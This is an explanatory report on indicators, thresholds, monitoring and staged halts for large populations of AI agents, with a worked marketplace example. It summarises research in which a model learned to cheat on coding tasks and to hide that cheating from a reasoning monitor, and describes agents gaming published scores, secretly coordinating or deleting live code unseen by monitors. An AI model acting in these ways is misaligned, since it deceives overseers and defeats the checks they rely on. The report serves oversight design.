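An alarm that is right 14% of the time may still be worth acting on. If responding prevents the failure whenever the alarm is right, it is worthwhile on average when the loss prevented is more than about seven times the cost of responding. Having an engineer check the logs for an hour easily meets this condition, but closing a marketplace for a week might not.

The same reasoning determines the threshold at which the indicator triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more failures but produces more false alarms. The next table compares three thresholds for the regulator's 1,000 marketplaces. The last three columns give the weighted total of errors, counting each false alarm as 1 and each missed failure as 5, 20 or 100.

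| Threshold | Failures missed | False alarms | Total cost, miss = 5 | Total cost, miss = 20 | Total cost, miss = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (detects 95%, false alarms 30%) | 1 | 294 | 299 | 314 | 394 |
| Middle (80%, 10%) | 4 | 98 | 118 | 178 | 498 |
| High (50%, 2%) | 10 | 20 | 70 | 220 | 1,020 |

Each threshold does the least harm in one of the three cases, so nobody can choose the best one from the data alone. *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013) argues for judging indicators by the decision policymakers face. The AUC averages over all possible preferences, which makes it useful for comparing indicators when nobody knows how much harm each kind of error does, but it doesn't provide a threshold for acting.

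Goldstone and colleagues set their model's threshold so that, in their matched samples, it misclassified about the same percentage of crises as of stable cases. When crises are rare, equal error rates produce far more false alarms than misses. This threshold suits people who think a missed crisis is much worse than a false alarm. That may well be right for a genocide, but the operators of an exchange that halts trading at every alarm might reasonably disagree.

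People may also disagree about where to set the threshold because pausing agents mostly hurts their operator, while a failure may mostly hurt customers. In that case, an operator that sets its own threshold has a reason to set it too high. Staff who see many false alarms may also stop responding to alarms altogether, a harm that the table leaves out.

### When the measure becomes a target

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody relies on it for control. This is known as Goodhart's law. A related law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in the same decade, holds that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor.

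Suppose a marketplace suspends sellers who deliver more than 5% of their orders late. A seller can get below 5% by promising delivery in ten days instead of four. The late rate then no longer shows how quickly customers get their goods, as Goodhart's law predicts. If the seller also ships more slowly because of the longer deadline, customers wait longer than they did before the rule existed, which is the kind of harm Campbell warned about.

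*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) tested this kind of effect in a randomised trial in Kenyan primary schools that rewarded teachers for their pupils' exam results. Scores rose on the exams that counted towards the rewards but not on other exams. Teachers held more exam-preparation sessions, but they did not attend more often or set more homework.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports experimental evidence of similar behaviour in AI. A model trained on coding tasks learned to cheat, and a second model could often detect the cheating by reading the first one's written reasoning. The researchers then penalised the first model in training whenever its reasoning looked suspicious. After enough of this training, it still cheated at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer revealed the cheating and so stopped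 being a useful indicator.

Indicators can mislead more when agents are able to read them. A human seller may take months to discover how a score works, but an agent can read the published formula and calculate the easiest way to satisfy it before making its first sale. If a thousand copies of the agent do this at once, the indicator may lose its meaning overnight, without a gradual decline that anyone could notice. One sign of this is an unusual number of agents just below the threshold.

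Scores can mislead even when no agent intends it. Suppose half the variation in agents' scores comes from ability and half from traits that raise scores without improving performance. Agents that score 10 points above average then perform only about 5 points better than average. An operator who copies the top scorers and deletes the rest spreads those traits along with ability, so scores rise twice as fast as performance.

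Törnberg warns that agents could write superficial reviews, trade favours, or use a manuscript to manipulate the AI referees evaluating it. Publishing the journal's rules and decisions makes it more accountable, but could also help agents coordinate in ways the rules don't allow. An operator can keep some checks secret, such as a random audit that affects nobody's score, and compare their results with the published indicator. If the two increasingly differ, agents have probably adapted to the indicator.

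An indicator can also appear less accurate because people act on it successfully. Suppose the regulator with 114 alarms prevents half of the 16 failures that the alarms correctly predict. Only 8 alarms are then followed by a failure, so 7% appear correct instead of 14%. Of the 12 marketplaces that still fail, 8 had an alarm, so the detection rate appears to fall from 80% to 67%. The credit gap may likewise seem to become a worse predictor if the Basel buffers work. An indicator can also appear more accurate because people react to it. For example, a published warning about a bank might start the run it predicts. Regulators should therefore record what they did after each alarm as well as what happened to the institution.

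### Failures that monitoring cannot prevent

Even an indicator that nobody games may come too late. Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring cannot remove the risk of certain irreversible failures, such as an executed trade, a sent payment or a production database deleted by an agent. If thousands of agents share a model, one fault could cause many such actions at once, which adds to the common-exposure problem.

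The argument assumes that the irreversible action takes no time, and that its rate depends only on what the agents are able to do, not on who is watching or how they respond. If such actions occur at random at a constant rate k per year, the chance of at least one in T years is

1 − e^(−kT).

With k = 0.02, the chance over ten years is about 18%. The formula doesn't include the number of monitors, their accuracy or their thresholds, so improving them doesn't change this figure. Taking away some of the agents' permissions can halve k, which lowers the chance to about 10%. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention works, and point out that trading firms already rely on it. A limit at the exchange gateway blocks an oversized order before it executes, whereas a monitor that detected the order afterwards couldn't undo it.

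The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that monitoring doesn't affect the rate. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the result depends on this assumption. Their simulation can only illustrate the result, because they built the assumption into it. How widely the result applies depends on how often the assumption holds.

It fails if an action takes time to become final, as when a bank holds each payment for a day. Nagaraj and Lee agree, but classify the delay as prevention because somebody has to build it into the system beforehand. The delay would achieve nothing without the monitor, though, so an institution may need both.

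It also fails if agents misbehave visibly before they do something irreversible and a monitor can stop them. Suppose the rate of irreversible failures is 0.01 a year in normal operation but 1 a year while agents are misbehaving, and they misbehave for ten days each year. The annual risk is about 3.6%. If a monitor ends the misbehaviour after one day, the risk falls to about 1.3%. Even a perfect monitor can't reduce it below the 1% risk from normal operation. Monitoring can therefore reduce the risk of an irreversible failure in some institutions, but some risk will remain as long as the agents can take the action.

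Nagaraj and Lee consider monitoring decisive for actions that people can still reverse, provided it is fast enough. In their example, a trading agent is drifting towards a borrowing limit and will reach it in 20 seconds. Each check provides a little evidence, and the monitor needs about 35 checks to detect the drift with a strict false-alarm setting of 0.1%. That takes about 3.5 seconds if it checks every tenth of a second, but over 17 minutes if it checks every 30 seconds. Relaxing the false-alarm setting to 1% would reduce the number of checks to about 24, but the slower monitor would still take about 12 minutes.

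Frequent checks don't help if they measure the wrong thing. Nagaraj and Lee imagine a coding agent whose monitors all count its destructive operations but don't record their targets. The agent could switch from deleting scratch files to deleting the live code without changing the count. Adding more monitors of the same kind would not reveal the switch.

Indicators can still help with irreversible failures, because people can also use them to make decisions beforehand. For example, the credit gap can lead regulators to strengthen banks years before a crisis. An operator could track how many agents can make irreversible payments above a certain size, and what share of those agents run on one model. If either figure rises, the operator could remove permissions, add a delay or move some agents to another model, without having to predict when a failure will happen.

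### Testing an indicator without a history of failures

Goldstone and colleagues had over a hundred crises to learn from, but Nagaraj and Lee observe that an operator may have seen "zero or one" failures across its whole population of agents. This makes the most important risk the hardest to estimate, and it means that a clean record is weak evidence of safety, as it is with common shocks.

Bank regulators face a similar problem and use stress tests to check whether a bank would survive a severe but plausible recession. In a reverse stress test, they start from the bank's failure and work backwards to what could have caused it. Nagaraj and Lee consider reverse stress tests especially important for AI agents, because nobody can list all the dangerous scenarios in advance. An approvals office could ask what would have to happen for half of all false applications to get through. One answer might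 be an update that makes every agent accept a certain forged document. The office could then introduce that fault in a test copy of its system and see whether its indicators change before false approvals accumulate.

By repeating such tests with and without a fault, the office can estimate how many failures an indicator detects and how many false alarms it raises. The tests can't show how often real faults occur, because the office chose how many to introduce. If half of the test runs contain a fault, most alarms will be right, as they were in the matched samples of countries. The office has to put a realistic failure rate into the formula above before deciding how much to trust an alarm.

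Nagaraj and Lee also suggest estimating the total risk in two independent ways. An operator can add up the risk from each agent, based on what the agent could do and how well the safeguards would contain it. The operator can also estimate the total from past incidents and general conditions, such as how many agents share a model. If the two estimates keep disagreeing, at least one is probably missing something, such as an unrecorded connection between agents. This method requires data from some past incidents, but they can be minor.

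Simulations can provide examples of institutional failure that the historical record lacks. Törnberg proposes giving several populations of agents the same models, tasks and resources, and changing only the rules. At a simulated journal, for example, researchers could make reviewing compulsory or voluntary, and have referees judge papers independently or after discussion. Testing all four combinations would show whether a rule that works alone also works alongside another. Compulsory reviewing might improve quality when referees judge independently, but encourage them to copy each other when they discuss papers first.

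Törnberg would measure what the agents achieve separately from whether they respect their limits. The first measurement could use manuscripts with known errors and research problems with checkable answers. The second would test whether agents pursue only authorised goals and resist unauthorised coordination. A combined score would hide cases where a population catches more errors because its members secretly share information.

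To validate an indicator, researchers could record it early in each run and see whether it predicts which populations later fail. They should count each population as one observation, however many agents it contains, because agents that interact are not independent. If 3 of 10 populations fail under one rule and 1 of 10 under another, the difference could easily be chance. The same rates with 100 populations under each rule would be strong evidence of a real difference. Researchers should also test the indicator under rules they did not use to develop it.

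The same design could test Goodhart's law. Researchers could give half of the populations the indicator's formula and a reward for keeping it low, and tell the other half nothing. If the indicator predicts failure only in the uninformed populations, an institution shouldn't publish it or attach rewards to it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Science of Agent Networks*, a call for research proposals, asks for metrics that can predict how a population's volatility changes with its size, variety and pattern of connections, including sudden "phase transitions".

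### Whether a simulated result carries over

A simulation can be internally consistent and still be wrong about a real institution. The most convincing test is to record a prediction from the simulation and then check it in the institution. Suppose a journal simulates its referees, and they catch 60% of planted errors when they see earlier scores and 75% when they don't. The journal could run the same comparison on its real manuscripts. A difference close to 15 percentage points would support the simulation. If the difference were close to zero, the journal should stop relying on the simulation for this decision, even if the simulated result was highly significant.

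Before that, researchers can repeat the simulation with other models, larger populations and agents that have the memory and tools they would have at work. If the effect reverses when GPT is replaced with Claude, it is unlikely to hold after the next update. They can also check whether the simulation reproduces facts that were not used to build it, such as how review times vary from week to week. Finally, they can compare the simulation's logs with real ones. If the simulated referees missed errors because they copied the first review, the real referees' logs should show the same pattern of copying. If the results match but the causes differ, the match might disappear when conditions change.

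Rare failures remain the hardest to predict, because a simulation that matches ordinary weeks may be wrong about a crisis. An institution can reduce this uncertainty by comparing the simulation's output with records of its largest disturbances, such as an outage at a model supplier or a sudden surge in applications. If the simulation correctly predicts the size of the backlog and the recovery time for several of these, the institution can be more confident in its predictions for somewhat larger shocks. For a shock ten times larger than any on record, the output is better treated as a scenario to prepare for than as a forecast.

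## From indicators to monitoring and action

An institution can prepare for large shocks only if somebody collects the indicator readings and has the authority to act on them. When hundreds of firms send agents into the same market, each firm has only some of the data, and few have much reason to share it.

### Why nobody sees the whole population

Suppose 40 firms each run a purchasing agent that normally averages one mistake a day. A bad update to a shared model doubles the rate, and each firm finds two mistakes. No firm is alarmed, because each would find two or more on about a quarter of ordinary days. Anyone who could add up the firms' figures would find 80 mistakes instead of about 40. If mistakes normally happen independently, a total that high would occur by chance less than once in a million days.

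| Who | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Deployers (the firms that run agents) | Their agents' instructions, and often whether an action was a mistake | Other firms' agents |
| Model suppliers | Requests from many firms, outages and version changes | What happened after an agent acted, and models that firms run on their own computers |
| Platforms, such as marketplaces and exchanges | Every participant's orders, prices and timing | Which model an agent runs on and what its principal wanted |
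| Regulators | Whatever they can require from the firms they supervise | Live activity, and often the model suppliers |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) likewise concludes that no single developer, deployer, platform or regulator has complete information. Only an organisation that runs every agent itself comes close to having it.

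Secrecy is one obstacle to monitoring. A firm's instructions to its agent may reveal its bargaining strategy, and a supplier may not want rivals to know how many customers a fault affected. The Financial Stability Board surveyed financial authorities in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. The resulting report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), notes that firms may hesitate to give details at public round tables, and that voluntary surveys suffer from selection bias. However, one authority got a very high response rate to a voluntary survey and attributed this to the simple questions.

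Firms can protect some secrets by sharing less detail. For example, a marketplace can give each model version a code, so that members learn that 300 agents share a model but not whose model it is. An agent's logs may also contain customers' private information, such as names, bank details or medical needs. Sharing counts instead of logs removes most of this information, though a count of one can still identify the only hospital in a town.

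Even when everyone is willing to report figures, the figures can be useless without common definitions. The FSB found that when firms modify a model from an outside supplier, some report it as third-party and others as internally developed. Suppose a bank has 50 AI models. It built 20, bought 10 that it uses unchanged, and bought 20 that it modified. Its third-party share is 20% if the modified models count as internally developed and 60% if they count as third-party. A regulator that added up such answers might mistake a change in labelling for a change in dependence on suppliers.

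### What financial authorities measure

The FSB report lists indicators that authorities can choose from, and divides them into direct and proxy indicators. A direct indicator measures the thing of interest, while a proxy measures something that should vary with it. The same number can be both. For example, the number of banks that use a certain model is direct evidence of their dependence on its supplier, but only a proxy for whether they will all sell at once.

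| Indicator | What it mainly measures | Do authorities collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firms using AI, by type of use | Adoption | Most collect adoption data, usually through surveys |
| AI patents, job advertisements and technology spending | Adoption, by proxy | Some, from public sources |
| Share of AI applications from outside suppliers | Dependence | Many ask about this |
| Critical services that rely on one supplier | Concentration | A few assess which services are critical |
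| Cost and time of changing supplier | Ease of replacement | Little sign of in-depth work |
| Number of firms using each pre-trained model | Correlated behaviour, by proxy | Few collect anything on correlation |
| Cyber incidents involving AI | Past failures | Many, but often within general incident data |

The first two rows measure adoption and provide almost no information about stability. For example, a bank could double its AI patents without giving an agent any new authority. The next three are more useful because they show how many firms a supplier's failure could disrupt and how hard the supplier would be to replace. Only the last two rows come close to measuring the agents' behaviour, and incident counts are lagging indicators. The menu has no measure of how quickly a market recovers or how often agents make the same mistake.

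The FSB reports that direct indicators of correlated behaviour, such as stress-test results or a measure of how AI models interact, are not currently available. It suggests statistically comparing AI adoption with price movements instead, but warns that cause and effect are hard to establish. One study it cites, by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, found that trading volume, price variability and the gap between buying and selling prices all changed with ChatGPT outages. Regulators could likewise treat each outage at a model supplier as a small natural test of how much a market depends on that supplier.

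Britain has some of the best published figures on suppliers. According to the FSB, surveys by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that outside suppliers had implemented 33% of AI uses in UK finance in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. The three largest model suppliers accounted for 44% of the model suppliers that firms named, up from 18%. Firms rated only about 16% of the uses implemented by outside suppliers as highly material, but no firm could see how many others relied on the same supplier for the same task.

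The data also arrive slowly. Fewer than half of the authorities collected monitoring data every year, and none did so more often. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about AI every two weeks, but the survey covers the largest financial firms unevenly and asks only whether they use AI or plan to. Annual data can show growing dependence on one supplier, but they are too infrequent to catch a fault as it spreads over an hour.

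The FSB has since turned to how firms should manage AI. In a 2026 consultation, it proposed 12 principles of governance and risk management for financial firms, according to Funcas (2026), a Spanish research foundation.

### The suppliers' finances

The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* of November 2026 adds the risk that the companies behind AI agents could fail financially, which logs of the agents' actions would not reveal. Its main findings on AI concern high share valuations and the growing use of debt to pay for AI infrastructure, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). UA.News' *ECB warns of AI borrowing and public debt risks in euro area* reports that by June, euro area banks had committed €24.3 billion to 165 large companies in the AI supply chain and their subsidiaries. The borrowers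 had not yet drawn €11 billion of this.

Bentzien's *Vujcic* reports a speech on 16 November in which Boris Vujčić, the bank's vice-president, described how the concern had changed. A year earlier, the bank had mostly worried that AI shares were overvalued. It now also worries about debt, concentrated exposures, faster adoption, cyberattacks and banks' reliance on a few critical suppliers. Vujčić also pointed to circular financing, in which a chip maker invests in an AI lab that promises to buy its chips.

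The €24.3 billion figure measures lending, so it can't show how agents behave. But a bank might run its agents on a model from a company it has also lent money to. If that company failed, the bank could lose the loan and the agents at the same time. The bank's credit department knows about the loan and its technology department knows about the model, so somebody needs to compare their records. A simple indicator would be the share of a bank's critical agents that run on models from its own borrowers.

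### Practices that still need measures

Casper and Mindermann's report recommends many actions but few measurements, which is the opposite weakness to that of the FSB's menu. One of its ten principles for managing agents is multi-agent stability, which means resilience to failures caused by agents' interactions, such as feedback loops and cascades. These failures can occur even when each agent seems safe by itself. Under this principle, developers set rules for how agents delegate tasks and share information, deployers test for behaviour that appears only when agents interact, and everyone involved is jointly responsible for testing deployments that have a model or tool in common.

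Casper and Mindermann also give examples of controls, such as a cap on the "blast radius" (how much of a system a single fault can damage) and limits on how many agents can run at once and how far an agent can pass a task down a chain of other agents. A deployer could follow all this advice and still not know whether its system had become more stable over the past year.

Most of these practices suggest a measurement. An operator can measure the blast radius by introducing a fault in a test copy and counting the accounts it reaches. For delegation, it can calculate the maximum number of agents one task can involve. If each agent can start five others and the chain can be three steps long, the maximum is 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156. Cutting the chain to two steps reduces it to 31. The operator can then compare the maximum with the largest group of agents its logs record for one task. If that group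 grows from 10 to 90 in a few months, this is a warning even though no task has exceeded the limit.

### Stopping agents in stages

When an indicator crosses a threshold, somebody has to decide how much activity to stop. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose tiered halts in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They are concerned that many limited agents could together reach a general intelligence that none has alone. Their safeguards are meant for a large future network of agents in a controlled market, but the halts could also suit present-day markets.

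The triggers include volatility, a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an abnormal share of resources, and agents creating new tools at a high rate. The market first responds locally, by automatically raising the cost of transactions or limiting the number of requests for the fastest agents or for one part of the market. The most severe response pauses all non-essential agent activity everywhere. A halt also sends the problem for analysis, and full operation resumes only after someone has classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

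Tomašev and colleagues set no numerical thresholds for these triggers, so each market would have to work out its own. Some triggers are also ambiguous. For example, transactions between agents might rise quickly because of a feedback loop or because a sale has started. Local limits are useful because slowing a few agents for ten minutes gives people time to find the cause and does little harm if the alarm is false.

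Stopping an agent can also be technically difficult, because it may have delegated parts of its task to other agents, which will carry on unless the system keeps track of them. Casper and Mindermann recommend putting the stop mechanism outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent can't interfere with it. They also recommend that whoever controls the environment where the agent runs reverse the agent's effects when necessary, because a stopped agent's orders remain in place.

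### How a halt can cause harm

A halt can leave work half finished. If an agent has paid for a shipment but not booked the lorry, stopping it may be worse than letting it complete one more step. A full pause also requires a list of essential activities, such as a hospital's orders for oxygen, and most operators will call their own agents essential if they are allowed to classify them.

Restarting can create a second problem, a backlog of requests. Suppose a marketplace receives 90 requests a minute and can handle 100. After a one-hour halt, 5,400 requests are waiting, and the backlog shrinks by only 10 a minute. The marketplace needs nine hours to catch up, or 18 if the agents sent each waiting request twice. The operator can shorten the delay by deleting duplicates and limit the harm by handling urgent requests first.

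People may also rush to act before a halt begins. In January 2016, China introduced two-stage halts for its stock markets. A 5% move in the main index paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index hit both limits on the first day, 4 January, and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the system that day and spoke of a "magnet effect", in which investors sell faster as a limit approaches for fear of soon being unable to sell. Prices were already under pressure, so it's unclear how much of the fall the halts caused.

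AI agents could react to an approaching limit faster than those investors did. Tomašev and colleagues would withhold details of the monitoring system from agents to keep them from gaming it. Secrecy might reduce the rush, but it would also make it harder for honest firms to plan for a halt. Agents might also move their orders to another marketplace and overload it. Milder measures have risks too, since speed limits made extreme outcomes worse in Meng and Chen's simulated market. An operator should therefore rehearse both the halt and the restart in a test copy, and record how many legitimate orders each delays.

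### One score or several

It would be convenient to have a single number that triggered a halt. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, comes close to providing the ingredients for one. Gong's model describes each AI-using participant with five variables between 0 and 1:

- autonomy, or how far the agent can act without human approval;
- diversity of models and data;
- coupling, or how far agents respond to the same signals at the same time;
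- concentration, or dependence on common suppliers;
- observability, or how well supervisors can reconstruct and stop what the agent does.

Gong expects agents to act more alike as coupling and concentration rise, and less alike as diversity rises. Gong also expects systemic risk to rise more than proportionally when autonomy and concentration grow faster than observability. These claims are plausible, but the model doesn't specify its functions or weights, so nobody can use it to calculate a market's risk. It treats efficiency, liquidity, volatility and systemic risk as separate outcomes. Gong's data come from the share prices of 31 companies around announcements about AI capabilities. They show what investors expected AI to do to those companies, and Gong states that they don't validate the model.

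Somebody could still average the five variables into one score, with diversity and observability reversed so that a higher score always means more risk. Suppose all five start at 0.5, so the score is 0.5. The firms in the market then all move towards one supplier that keeps excellent logs, which raises both concentration and observability to 0.9. The score stays at 0.5 because the two changes cancel out. Supervisors can now investigate mistakes much more easily, but one outage could stop nearly every agent.

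Changing the weights in a combined score would only change which changes in the indicators offset each other. In the fund experiment by Anand and colleagues, a score that averaged coordination and resistance to runs might make the Q-learning investors and the language models look equally safe, because each did better on one of the two measures.

Even a single component can hide a danger. Gong measures how alike agents act by averaging the correlation over all pairs. Suppose that 100 of a market's 500 agents always act identically and the other 400 act independently. Only 4,950 of the 124,750 pairs are correlated, so the average is a harmless-looking 0.04 even though a fifth of the agents act identically. Reporting the size of the largest group that acts alike would reveal this.

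A regulator with a thousand marketplaces could reasonably use a combined score to decide which to inspect first. But it needs the separate readings to choose a response, because high concentration and poor logs have different remedies.

### A marketplace with 500 purchasing agents

The following example uses invented numbers and thresholds to show how separate indicators can lead to different actions. Suppose 500 firms each use one AI agent to buy supplies on the same marketplace, and together the agents place 600 orders an hour. Three hundred of the agents run on one base model and the rest on two others. An order counts as unusually large if it is more than three times what the firm normally buys of that product.

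| Indicator | Baseline | Threshold | Who holds the data | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of agents on the most common base model | 45% | 50% | Deployers, checked with model suppliers | Sellers wait two hours before shipping unusually large orders |
| Share of test requests that most agents get wrong in the same way | 1% | 4% | Marketplace | A person approves orders of that type |
| Branching ratio of orders | 0.3 | 0.6 | Marketplace, with deployers' logs | Hide live stock levels from agents for an hour |
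| Time to clear unfilled orders after the 09:00 rush | 10 minutes | 25 minutes | Marketplace | Slow down the busiest agents |
| Share of planted wrong orders that firms' reviewers catch | 80% | 60% | Deployers | Lower the amount agents can spend without approval |
| Price of a fixed basket of goods, compared with other marketplaces | 1% higher | 5% higher | Marketplace | Look for the cause and contact deployers |

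If each indicator crossed its threshold by chance on one day in a hundred, independently of the others, there would be at least one false alarm on about 6% of days. The responses are therefore designed to cause fairly little disruption, and none stops the whole market.

The first indicator crossed its threshold months ago and now stands at 60%. Nobody could persuade the firms to change models, so the marketplace introduced the two-hour wait.

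At 09:00 one day, the supplier of the most common model updates it. The agents on that model now misread goods sold in cases of 12 and order 12 times the amount needed. The 300 agents place 360 orders an hour, and a tenth are for such goods, so 36 orders an hour are faulty. Each firm can expect a faulty order about every eight hours. Reviewers check only one order in twenty.

| Indicator | Before the update | 10:00 | 10:20 |
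|---|---|---|---|
| Share on the most common model | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Shared mistakes in tests | 1%, the night before | No new test | No new test |
| Branching ratio | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Time to clear unfilled orders | 10 minutes | Over 60 minutes | Over 80 minutes |
| Planted errors caught by reviewers | 80%, last month | No new test | No new test |
| Basket price | 1% higher | 3% higher | 6% higher |

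The first new alarm comes at 09:25, when unfilled orders still haven't cleared. The marketplace slows its busiest agents, which doesn't help, because the faulty agents are placing the usual number of orders. Sellers begin to run out of stock. Agents on the other two models aren't faulty, but they see the shortages and buy early. At 10:20 the branching ratio crosses its threshold and the marketplace hides the stock levels, which stops the early buying but not the faulty orders.

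To find out why the basket price is high, the operator compares the order records with its register of base models at 10:30. Excluding the early buying, agents on the updated model have placed 64 of the morning's 71 unusually large orders, or 90%, though they normally place only 60% of orders. The operator needed both sets of records to see this. The deployers' reviewers have caught about two of the 54 faulty orders so far, at two different firms, and each firm assumed the mistake was its own.

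The operator now requires a person to approve every unusually large order from agents on that model. In the two hours before the supplier restores the old version at 12:30, the rule blocks 72 faulty orders and delays about 13 sound ones. A full pause would have blocked the same 72 faulty orders, but also more than 1,100 sound ones.

Because of the two-hour wait, all 54 earlier orders are still in the sellers' warehouses at 10:30, and the operator cancels them. If sellers had shipped within half an hour, as they used to, 36 would already have left. The most useful response was therefore the wait itself, which the marketplace had introduced months earlier because of an indicator that didn't change on the day.

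Before lifting the rule, the operator sends test requests for goods sold in cases and waits until the branching ratio has stayed below 0.4 for an hour. It then releases the agents 50 at a time, so that any remaining fault would affect only the first group.

The marketplace might have missed a subtler fault. If the update had made the agents order 10% too much of everything, no order would have been unusually large, and total demand would have risen by only 6%. Prices might hardly have moved, and firms might not have noticed until their next stock count. Test requests with known answers would have been the most likely way to detect this fault, but the marketplace had run them the night before the update. It could run them again right after each update if suppliers announce them.
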